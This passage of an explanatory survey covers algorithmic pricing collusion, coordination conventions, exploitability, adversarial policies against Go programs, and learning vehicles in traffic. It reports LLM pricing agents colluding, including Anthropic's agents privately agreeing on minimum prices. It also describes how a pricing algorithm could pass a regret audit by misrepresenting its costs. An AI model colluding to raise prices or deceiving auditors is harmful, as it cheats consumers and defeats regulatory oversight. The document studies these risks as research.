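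In the most telling test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed each agent's most profitable long-run plan against its partner's fixed strategy. On average, that plan earned 17.5% more than the agent's actual behaviour, and at least one agent could have done better in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. This seems to contradict the 2020 paper, which found both agents playing a best response in about half of sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check considered only single departures from the learned strategy, while theirs allows a plan with many. The gain also depended on training, averaging 10.4% in five pairs trained until their strategies stabilised, as in the original experiment.

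So the learned reactions deter an agent that cuts its price once and then returns to its usual pricing, but they would not deter one that worked out how its rival reacts and planned around it. The calculation assumes that the rival never adapts, so the extra profit might not last against a rival that keeps learning. Still, it is hard to say that a credible threat sustains the high prices when, in nearly every pair, there was a better plan that neither agent had found.

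The learned behaviour is also specific to each pair of agents. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different training runs, with learning off, the price version of the collusion measure fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had rematched agents with learning on. The agents' profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again. They finished learning in less than a tenth of the original time, with a somewhat lower profit gain than before the rematch.

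In a pre-registered experiment, *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) found that agents learn to charge higher prices if they keep the same partner. The operator of an online marketplace often decides which sellers meet, so it could rotate them to keep prices down. How well this works would depend on whether the operator can rotate sellers faster than they learn.

### High prices without threats

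Prices might still rise if a regulator banned retaliation altogether, even if each seller were trying to maximise its own revenue. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved this for a market in which one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and a second seller then chooses its own pricing policy. A no-regret algorithm does at least as well in the long run as any single fixed price.

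A small example shows how. One customer arrives in each period and buys from the cheaper of two sellers at any whole-number price up to 10. Supplying the customer costs nothing. The first seller is a no-regret learner. The second seller tosses a coin in each period and charges 5 on heads and 10 on tails, whatever the first seller does. The learner's options include these:

| Learner's price | Chance of selling | Average profit |
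|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 8 | 50% | 4 |
| 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 25% (half of all ties) | 2.5 |

The learner settles on 9. The second seller charges 5 half the time and makes the sale only then, so it averages 2.5. The customer pays 5 half the time and 9 the other half. That averages 7, but competition between two such sellers would normally push the price down to 1 or 2.

Neither seller is threatening the other, because the coin flip doesn't depend on the learner's price. The learner has also done nothing wrong, since 9 is its best reply to the coin. The second seller accepts losing half the customers because the learner would undercut any single price above 2 every time, so the second seller would earn nothing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that high prices follow from any no-regret learner and any policy that earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing would.

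High prices can also persist because learning stops. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses Q-learners that experiment only for a limited time, with any number of firms and any finite set of prices. Once they stop experimenting, the agents settle on fixed prices. The paper gives conditions under which prices above the competitive level persist, and a lower bound on the probability that they emerge. Some, but not all, of the strategies that meet these conditions involve punishment and reward.

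### Petrol stations in Germany

All the evidence so far comes from theory and simulation, mostly with Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Data from real markets can show whether pricing software raises prices, but much less about why.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where algorithmic pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the researchers looked for sudden, lasting shifts in behaviour typical of an algorithm, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to a rival. Most of these shifts happened around the time the software became available.

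A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead. A station might adopt the software because its local market was already changing, and its margins might have risen anyway. The team therefore predicted which stations would adopt from decisions at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions around any one station.

Adoption raised margins, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. If the software had merely become better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without local competition should have seen margins rise too. In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues also found that in two-station markets, margins rose only if both stations had adopted. Asker and colleagues, citing the working paper, put the increase at up to 38%.

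The pattern is what one would expect if the algorithms had learned not to compete, but other explanations are possible:

- The team inferred adoption from prices, so it may have misclassified some stations.
- Headquarters may have changed other things at the same time, such as staff targets or supply contracts, and these could also have affected margins.
- Nobody outside the firms could see what the software did. It may have been a learner, a set of fixed rules, or one supplier's program running at both stations.

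Fixed rules can raise prices too. Suppose one seller reprices every hour and the other once a week. If the slow seller cuts its price, the fast one can match it within the hour, so the cut wins few customers and the slow seller has little reason to make it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises Brown and MacKay's research on pricing technology, which found that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing, prices rise for all of them.

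### Language models as sellers

A language model agent can set prices without any training in the market, so the objection that learning takes years does not apply to it. Fish and colleagues were the first to test such agents for collusion. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they wanted to know whether modern AI systems would collude without needing the long training that Q-learners do or being as easy for competitors to exploit.

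Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in a pricing game like the one Calvano and colleagues used, ran it for 300 periods, and measured prices over the last 50. Each agent saw past prices and profits and wrote notes for its later self. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. One version of the prompt included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, but higher with the first. In their notes, the agents often wrote that they were not cutting prices because they wanted to avoid a price war.

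Newer and smaller models than GPT-4 behave similarly. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used the same set-up with a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, but left out the notes about future plans. To make accidental collusion less likely, the researchers told the agents that first-round prices had been within five cents of the competitive price. The agents still learned to collude. Adding random noise to the game did not reduce the collusion and, if anything, made it worse.

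Most of these experiments involve two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that economic theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and was meant to maximise its own profit.

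In one version, the agents had a private channel and began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In the other version, Anthropic removed all direct communication, and the agents used the public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

The second result needs more care than the first, because identical sellers in a perfectly competitive market would also all charge the same price. Equal prices indicate collusion only if they stay well above the wholesale price. The agents were also similar to one another, and Anthropic presents the games as an example of conformity. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they can stop competing without persuading one another. Sellers using models from different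 companies might find this harder.

### What the law requires

In the United States and the European Union, whether collusion is illegal generally depends on some form of agreement between the firms. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high merely by watching one another, as "not in itself unlawful". In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices". Concerted practices are looser forms of coordination, but they still require some contact between the firms, so a firm may adapt independently to what it sees its rivals do.

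These rules were still the starting point in late 2026, and they fit learning agents badly. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that regulators traditionally depend on finding explicit collusion. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners exchanged no messages and had not been told to cooperate, so there was no explicit collusion to find. The team adds that the law tolerates tacit collusion partly because experts thought people could rarely manage it and partly because it is hard to remedy. Although a court can forbid two managers to meet, it can hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices.

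In one of Anthropic's two games, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices in written messages, the kind of evidence that competition authorities look for. It is less clear whether this makes their owners parties to an agreement they knew nothing about. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors strictly treat an algorithm as under its firm's control, much as an employee is, so the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. Under either legal system, it would be much harder to establish liability in the other game, where the agents only watched the listings board.

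Recent action in the United States has mostly concerned software that competitors share. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents, alleging that landlords gave it private data that helped them align their prices. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies the state's competition law to "common pricing algorithms", which two or more firms use and which draw on competitors' data. Neither the lawsuit nor the law addresses two firms whose separate programs each learn from public prices that it is more profitable not to compete. In Europe, the Commission issued a 2025 call for tenders on "Modern pricing and risks of collusion", cited in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026).

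### Auditing a pricing algorithm

Regulators can make a program repeat its decisions, which they cannot do with a manager. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulation of the firm's market. The results might be difficult to interpret, as the dispute over the forced price cut shows. One team saw the price war as a cartel's punishment, while another saw it as a mechanical return to old prices.

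*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes a test that avoids this dispute by checking only whether a seller passed up profit that a competitor would have taken. The test measures *calibrated regret*. For each price the seller charged, the auditor takes the periods when it charged that price and calculates how much more the best alternative price would have earned if rivals' prices had stayed the same. In Asker and colleagues' market, where supply costs 2, a seller that shares the market at a price of 8 earns 3 per period but could have earned 5.90 by charging 7.90. Its regret is 2.90 per period, so it fails. Two sellers that share the market at 2.10 earn 0.05 each, and both pass because neither could have earned more at another price when prices are set in steps of 0.10.

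The auditor uses a record of the seller's data and sets a limit on regret. A seller whose true regret is within the limit should pass with high probability, and one whose estimated regret is at least twice the limit should fail with high probability. The record may not contain enough information about what would have happened at other prices, so the paper shows how to modify a pricing algorithm to collect the missing data. This modification slightly reduces profit and takes a little more time.

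A weaker test would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price over the whole record. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that this test is too weak, because a rival can manipulate algorithms that pass only this test into charging high prices. The result of an audit also depends on which seller is checked. In the coin-toss example, the learner has no regret and would pass even the stricter test, so an audit of the learner alone would find nothing wrong even though customers pay 7. The seller with the coin would fail, since it could have charged 8 and made every sale.

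The auditor must also know the seller's costs, and Hartline and colleagues show that an algorithm can pass the test by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. If the seller that charges 8 could make its cost look like 7.90 instead of 2, it would appear to earn 0.05 per period at its current price and nothing by undercutting at 7.90, so it would pass. An auditor using this test would therefore need independent evidence of the seller's costs.

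## Does learned behaviour survive new partners and opponents?

The pricing agents in the previous section kept prices high with their training partners, but much less so with agents from other training runs. Similarly, agents that train together toward a shared goal can come to depend on one another's habits, and testing them with the same partners will not reveal this.

### Why separate pairs learn different conventions

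A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that works only because others follow it too, such as driving on the left. Suppose two agents want to meet, and each can go to the station or the square. Both earn 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise. If the first agent goes to the station with probability p and the second with probability q, the expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and its slope in p is 2q − 1. The first agent therefore learns to go to the station more often if q is above one half, and less often if q is below it. The second agent responds to p in the same way. If both start near even odds, almost any small random imbalance grows until they always choose the same place.

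Each trained pair then meets every time, but it settles on a place at random, so about half of all pairs use the station and half use the square. Agents from different pairs therefore fail to meet half the time on average, although any particular two either always meet or never do. More training would not help, because each agent already does as well as possible with its own partner. With ten equally good places, agents from different pairs would miss each other nine times in ten.

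*Zero-shot coordination* means working successfully with a partner never met in training. Researchers often estimate it by *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), 30 self-play runs on a tiny card game settled on different conventions, and agents with different conventions failed when paired.

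Suppose two agents that have never trained together are trying to meet at one of two places. If they can try again after a miss, they could form a convention during play. They will miss each other forever if both change place after every miss, but only once on average if each changes with probability one half. However, an agent whose training partner always turns up gets little practice at recovering from a miss.

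### Other-Play and Hanabi

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed self-play so that agents could not rely on arbitrary choices. Their method, Other-Play, maximises

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where J is the team's return and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the station and the square.

In the simplest test of Other-Play, two agents choose among ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so agents trained separately match one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-Play treats the nine as interchangeable, so all agents choose the tenth and earn 0.9. The method works here because one lever is different. If the agents had to choose between two identical meeting places, they could do no better than matching half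 the time.

Hu and colleagues also used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints about colour or rank. Agents trained by a leading self-play method scored 23.97 out of 25 with their own partners but 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play, which shuffled the colours separately for each agent, raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding a task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable raised it to 22.07.

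The team then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. This self-play agent was better than those in the cross-play comparison above, and had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Its much lower score with people shows that an agent can play well with agents trained the same way and still be a poor partner for others.

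Other-Play also needs someone to list the game's symmetries, and it cannot remove conventions that do not depend on those symmetries. One of its Hanabi agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) has agents interpret past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, so hints cannot acquire secret meanings. In three-player Hanabi, its basic version scored 20.52 with its own partners and 20.41 in cross-play, while Other-Play's score fell from 23.98 to 17.36.

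### Agents that write their own policies

Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a kitchen, is another common test. Carroll and colleagues used it in 2019 to study play with people, and argued for training agents with a model of human behaviour. A newer version, Overcooked V2, includes kitchens in which partners must form a convention during play. In Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, the older methods did badly there. These are average scores over its six kitchens:

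| Method | With its own partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play (training with many partners) | 58 | 16 |
| Program written by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

In the last two rows, a language model had two hours to write a program that plays the game. It was told to make the program work well with independently written partners, but it could not see the programs from other runs. It tested drafts by having them play with copies of themselves, and Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test them with. Each model did this six times, with differently worded prompts, and the finished programs played without the model's help. Programs by different models also worked well together.

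The results depended on the instructions. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher in self-play but dropped further in cross-play. Greater skill can therefore make agents better at exploiting arbitrary conventions, and does not by itself remove them.

The programs may also work together because the models learned similar things from similar text, which could lead separate models to the same choice. Memorised solutions are probably not the main reason, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and programs also coordinated well in two new ones. The driving experiment in the first section is consistent with shared knowledge helping models coordinate, since the two models rarely blocked the emergency vehicle unless researchers had trained them on different national rules. Hammond and colleagues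 caution that their simple test leaves out complex sensors and continuous control.

The effect of the choice of partner is clearest in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues tested agents with four kinds of partner, including bots trained on records of human games and a bot that follows conventions popular with human players. They counted a lost game as zero, so their scores cannot be compared with those of the board game club.

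| Agent | Own partner | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot with human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (IPPO) | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with more random exploration | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions in writing | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

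The second agent looks almost perfect in cross-play but does badly with both kinds of human-like partner. Chirra and colleagues therefore treat good cross-play as necessary but not sufficient. Their best overall results came from a neural network that learned by self-play while partly imitating a program written to follow the human conventions. When the network imitated GPT-6 Astra's programs, it scored between 21.75 and 24.28 with all four kinds of partner.

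Training with more varied partners requires choosing which ones to include. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method for two-player games that selects environments and co-players together, because a co-player's difficulty can depend on the environment. Researchers must also choose test partners, and Chirra and colleagues point out that varying seeds, network designs and algorithms makes a test population diverse without making it resemble the partners an agent will really meet.

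### The Melting Pot protocol

Most of these tests involve teams with a shared reward. Melting Pot, a collection of tests from DeepMind, covers mixed-motive games as well. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced it with about 85 test scenarios. The second version, which Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe in *Melting Pot 2.0*, has more than 250 scenarios in over 50 games. The protocol works as follows:

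1. A researcher picks a game, such as Clean Up or a stag hunt on a grid, and trains a *focal population* of agents in it by any method and for any length of time.
2. The makers of Melting Pot have separately trained a *background population* of bots for the same game, often with special rewards that produce a particular behaviour. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans the river only if others do. The researcher's agents must not train with these bots.
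3. A test scenario mixes the two populations. In "resident" scenarios the focal agents are the majority, and in "visitor" scenarios they are the minority. A third kind fills every place with copies of one focal agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that.
4. The agents play without any further training.
5. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone. In the 2021 experiments, the team rescaled it so that the worst agent tested got 0 and the best got 1. The comparison included agents that acted at random and "exploiters" trained directly on the test scenario.

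Some agents did well in training but badly in the tests. In the stag hunt, two kinds of agent trained on a shared reward matched their selfish counterparts during training, but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained on a shared reward did significantly better than random. In a chemistry game, one method produced specialists that worked well as a team, but groups of copies of one specialist did badly.

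A good score shows that agents can cope with unfamiliar behaviour in a familiar game, but not that they treat others well, because the score excludes the bots' returns. For example, an agent can raise its score by exploiting trusting bots in a prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the bots' average return and how equally it is shared among them. The bots' average return was usually higher when they played with agents trained on a shared reward.

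The rescaled score also depends on which agents the researchers compare. The best agent in the comparison scores 1, even if it performs poorly. The exploiters are also an imperfect upper limit because they sometimes lost to ordinary agents, either because the bots were too strong to learn against or because the exploiters' selfishness backfired in games that required cooperation.

An agent with a high average score can also have a serious weakness. Suppose nine out of ten bots in the stag hunt from the first section hunt stag and the tenth hunts hare. An agent that always hunts stag averages 3.6 and beats one that always hunts hare, which gets 3. But if the partner does whatever harms the agent most, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter still gets 3.

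### Exploitability

*Exploitability* measures what an opponent could gain by learning to beat one fixed policy. In a two-player game with directly opposed interests, it is

max J(π′, π) − v,

where π is the fixed policy, π′ is any policy the opponent could use, J is the opponent's expected return and v is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it averages 0.25. Because v is 0 in this game, the agent's exploitability is 0.25. The same agent breaks even against a copy of itself and against an opponent that plays at random, so neither test would reveal the weakness.

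Researchers can calculate a policy's worst-case loss exactly only in small games. In larger ones, they freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it. The loss this opponent causes is a lower bound on the worst case, since a better opponent might cause more. If the new opponent fails, the policy may be robust, or the opponent may have been too weak.

The measure can mislead in mixed-motive games, where an opponent's gain is not always the agent's loss. In a stag hunt, for example, the best reply to a partner that always hunts stag is to hunt stag too, which benefits both players. To find out how vulnerable an agent is in these games, researchers have to measure the agent's own losses, including those against partners that accept lower payoffs to harm it.

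Two agents can be evenly matched and still differ greatly in how easily opponents can exploit them. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studied the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses moves with a neural network alone. Rubin's agent also searches ahead, and one version won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Newly trained opponents ended up winning 90.1% of games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against a version of the search agent. The two comparisons used different settings, and the search agent knew its opponent's list of cards when it faced the newly trained opponents, which probably helped it.

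How easily an agent trained by plain self-play can be exploited depends on the game. *GARIP* (2026) compares plain self-play with methods that hold an agent's policy close to a reference policy during training. In a version of the Coin Game with opposed interests, a reference policy that moved with training made agents much harder to exploit. In one board game, though, plain self-play produced the agent that was hardest to exploit. A new opponent won only 25% of games against it, and it also beat the other agents head to head. *GARIP* attributes this to the fact that learning does not cycle in that game, which left no instability for the reference policy to correct.

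### Adversarial policies in robot contests and Go

An *adversarial policy* wins by making a particular opponent play badly. Gleave and colleagues first demonstrated such policies in 2020, in contests between simulated humanoid robots trained by self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the adversary could often win just by causing small changes in its victim's movements. However, those robots were less skilled than people, so poor training might explain their weakness.

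The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human and learned mostly by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat it in more than 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo evaluates large ring-shaped groups of stones as safe when they are about to be captured. Other strong Go programs have the same weakness, and human experts have used it to beat them.

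More search gave KataGo only limited protection against the adversary. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". By one estimate, 64 visits are enough for superhuman play, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested each of three defences against newly trained adversaries. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start a small share of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The second was to train an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The third was to build a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

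| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Special positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions (December 2023 network) | 65,536 | 27% |
| Special positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the institute FAR.AI's account of the same research. Training on the special positions was not as close to solving the problem as that figure might suggest. The May 2024 network was stronger and had trained on more such positions, yet a further adversary still beat it in 56% of games. The earlier figure probably reflected the limits of the adversary as well as the strength of the defence.

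The defences worked against familiar attacks. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but a separately trained one won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits per move. That adversary won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder but did not stop them. Nearly all the reliable attacks used some variation of the ring. People can handle the variations easily once they know the idea, but what the networks learned about one shape did not carry over to the next.

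The vision transformer failed too, so the older network design cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program faces only an opponent with the same blind spots. They suggest training against more varied opponents or updating the defender while it is in use. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. *ResTNet* (2024) mixed the old and new network designs and lost to the ring attack less often, but Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests do not show how well current versions would resist attack.

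### What a test with familiar partners leaves open

A larger test with the same partners or opponents answers the same question more precisely. Rubin played 10,000 games with the competition's official referee and time limit and found that the search agent beats ByteRL 51.35% of the time, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. That version of the agent searched more than the versions in the exploitability test, so it is still unknown how easily a trained opponent could beat it. Likewise, two agents could meet at the station a million times in a row, and each would still have an even chance of missing a new partner.

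For a team, cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, is an easy first check. Tests with partners from other developers and against records of human behaviour give better evidence of how the team will perform outside the laboratory. An agent with rivals also needs to be tested against an opponent trained specifically to beat it, and against a new one after every repair. The agent's learning is usually turned off during even these tests, so the results may no longer apply if it continues to learn after release.

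## What happens when learning agents control traffic?

Road traffic is a large-scale mixed-motive setting. All drivers gain when traffic flows freely, but each wants the fastest route, and taking it slows everyone else on it. Learning agents could choose routes for automated vehicles, time the signals at junctions or adjust cars' speeds to break up stop-and-go waves. In route choice, selfish agents can end up with a bad result even if they learn perfectly.

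### Braess's paradox

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination every morning. The route through town A begins with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and ends with a wide road, which takes 45 minutes however many people use it. The route through town B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. If 2,000 drivers take each route, every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching.

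The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver can now use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones, which at first takes only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Once all 4,000 drivers switch to this route, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and every trip takes 80. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect, now called Braess's paradox, in 1968.

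Better learning would not help, because a narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes and so is faster than the 45-minute road whatever the other drivers do. Selfish learners with accurate value estimates end up making the 80-minute trip, just as they would end up defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. This is also a potential game, so drivers who take turns switching to faster routes are sure to settle, but only on the 80-minute trip.

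The average trip takes longer than it needs to because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. One more car on a narrow road with x cars adds a hundredth of a minute to each of their trips, or x/100 minutes in total. The first driver to use the link saves about 25 minutes and delays the others by a total of about 20, so total travel time falls. The last driver saves 5 minutes and delays the others by a total of 40. The average trip is shortest, at about 64.7 minutes, when 500 drivers use the link and 1,750 take each of the old routes. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

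A designer could make each vehicle minimise its own travel time plus β times the delay it causes. A narrow road then counts as (1 + β)x/100 minutes. With β at 1, drivers are indifferent between the narrow and wide roads when x is 2,250, which gives the best outcome. With β below 0.125, nothing changes, because drivers still prefer a full narrow road to a wide one.

The outcome also depends on who owns the cars. Suppose one company runs 1,600 of the cars and wants to shorten their average trip, while the other 2,400 drivers all use the link. The company does best by sending 500 cars over the link and 550 along each old route, which cuts its average from 80 minutes to 76.2. It benefits from spreading its cars out because they delay one another. The other drivers gain even more, since their trips now take 69 minutes.

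### Ten learning vehicles on two routes

In Braess's example, the only equilibrium is bad, but learning vehicles can also fail to find a good equilibrium when one exists. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 drivers choosing between two routes. The shorter route ends at a give-way sign, and the longer one has priority there. Trips average 53.1 seconds if everyone takes the shorter route and 65.9 if everyone takes the longer one, and both patterns are equilibria.

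The team let simulated human drivers settle on a route and then replaced some of them with selfish learning vehicles. A single learning vehicle found the best route with every algorithm tested. With ten (45% of the traffic), only two of seven algorithms converged. These are the average trips, in seconds, when the drivers began in the better equilibrium:

| Algorithm | Automated vehicles | Human drivers | Converged |
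|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 57.4 | 51.2 | Yes |
| IPPO | 59.1 | 55.9 | Yes |
| QMIX | 67.9 | 66.2 | No |
| Independent Q-learning | 68.7 | 67.9 | No |
| VDN (a simpler relative of QMIX) | 69.1 | 67.1 | No |
| Soft actor-critic, centralised training | 69.3 | 70.1 | No |
| Soft actor-critic, independent learning | 72.1 | 71.5 | No |

With the last five algorithms, the vehicles were still choosing almost at random after thousands of simulated days, and trips were longer for everyone. Some algorithms began to fail with as few as three to five learning vehicles.

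The give-way sign helps explain why. A vehicle that tries the longer route has priority at the junction, so it holds up vehicles on the shorter one. So while several vehicles are experimenting, the shorter route looks slower than it would be if everyone used it. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) measured such delays by rerunning the simulation with one vehicle removed. In one case, removing a single car from the longer route saved a car on the shorter route 21 seconds.

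They then added this delay to the vehicles' rewards, weighted very heavily. Under MAPPO, trip times fell from 62.0 to 57.7 seconds for automated vehicles and from 64.4 to 51.1 seconds for human drivers. The vehicles came close to the best choices after as few as 100 days. But this was an easy case for a social reward, because the best outcome for everyone was also the best for each vehicle. The team also ran a test in the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where those two outcomes differ, with 10 automated vehicles among 111 drivers. There, counting delay to everyone reduced total travel time by a negligible amount, from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds.

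### Learning vehicles in real road networks

Most of the evidence on larger networks comes from the same research group, at Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Its studies all use SUMO, a simulator that moves every car individually.

In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör. After 1,000 days, they replaced 377 of the drivers (31%) with automated vehicles, each of which used its own deep Q-learner to choose among three routes. The vehicles learned for 3,000 days while human behaviour stayed fixed, and then both humans and vehicles learned for another 2,000 days.

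Selfish vehicles shortened their own trips by 4.57% and lengthened human drivers' trips by 0.70%. They filled the best routes, and some human drivers moved to slower ones. The "altruistic" vehicles tried to minimise the average trip of all traffic around them, but the overall average rose by 7.06%. Their own trips became 23.06% longer, and human trips became 0.27% shorter. They probably failed to reduce the average because a shared reward gives a weak learning signal. The networks' prediction errors generally fell during training, but the altruistic vehicles' rewards did not improve steadily.

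The group then built a larger benchmark, *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), which tested four algorithms in three towns, with 40% of drivers switching to automated vehicles. Independent Q-learning and IPPO trained each vehicle to minimise its own travel time, while MAPPO and QMIX trained vehicles to minimise the fleet's. Training lasted 6,000 simulated days. The table compares average trip times in minutes under the best of these algorithms in each town with those under a fixed rule, in which every automated vehicle takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads.

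| Town | Drivers | All human | Best algorithm | Automated vehicles | Human drivers (approx.) | Automated vehicles, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Arnoult | 222 | 3.15 | QMIX | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.01 |
| Provins | 523 | 2.80 | IPPO | 2.92 | 2.85 | 2.76 |
| Ingolstadt | 1,035 | 4.21 | QMIX | 4.55 | 4.23 | 4.37 |

In all three towns, the fixed rule gave automated vehicles shorter trips than any learned algorithm did. QMIX beat the human average only in Saint-Arnoult, in two of three runs. Extending its training to 20,000 days did not help. Independent Q-learning and MAPPO failed to converge and did about as well as choosing routes at random. These results are the best of three runs, so a typical run would have been worse.

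A newer study got better results on two of the same networks. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, used REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, with independent learners and 10,000 days of training. Each vehicle saw an estimate of the current travel time on each route. In Ingolstadt, with 40% of vehicles automated, the results depended on β, the weight on delay to others:

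| Change in average trip | β = 0 (selfish) | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | 3.74% shorter | 3.79% shorter |
| Human drivers | 1.66% longer | 1.06% longer |
| Everyone | 0.50% shorter | 0.88% shorter |

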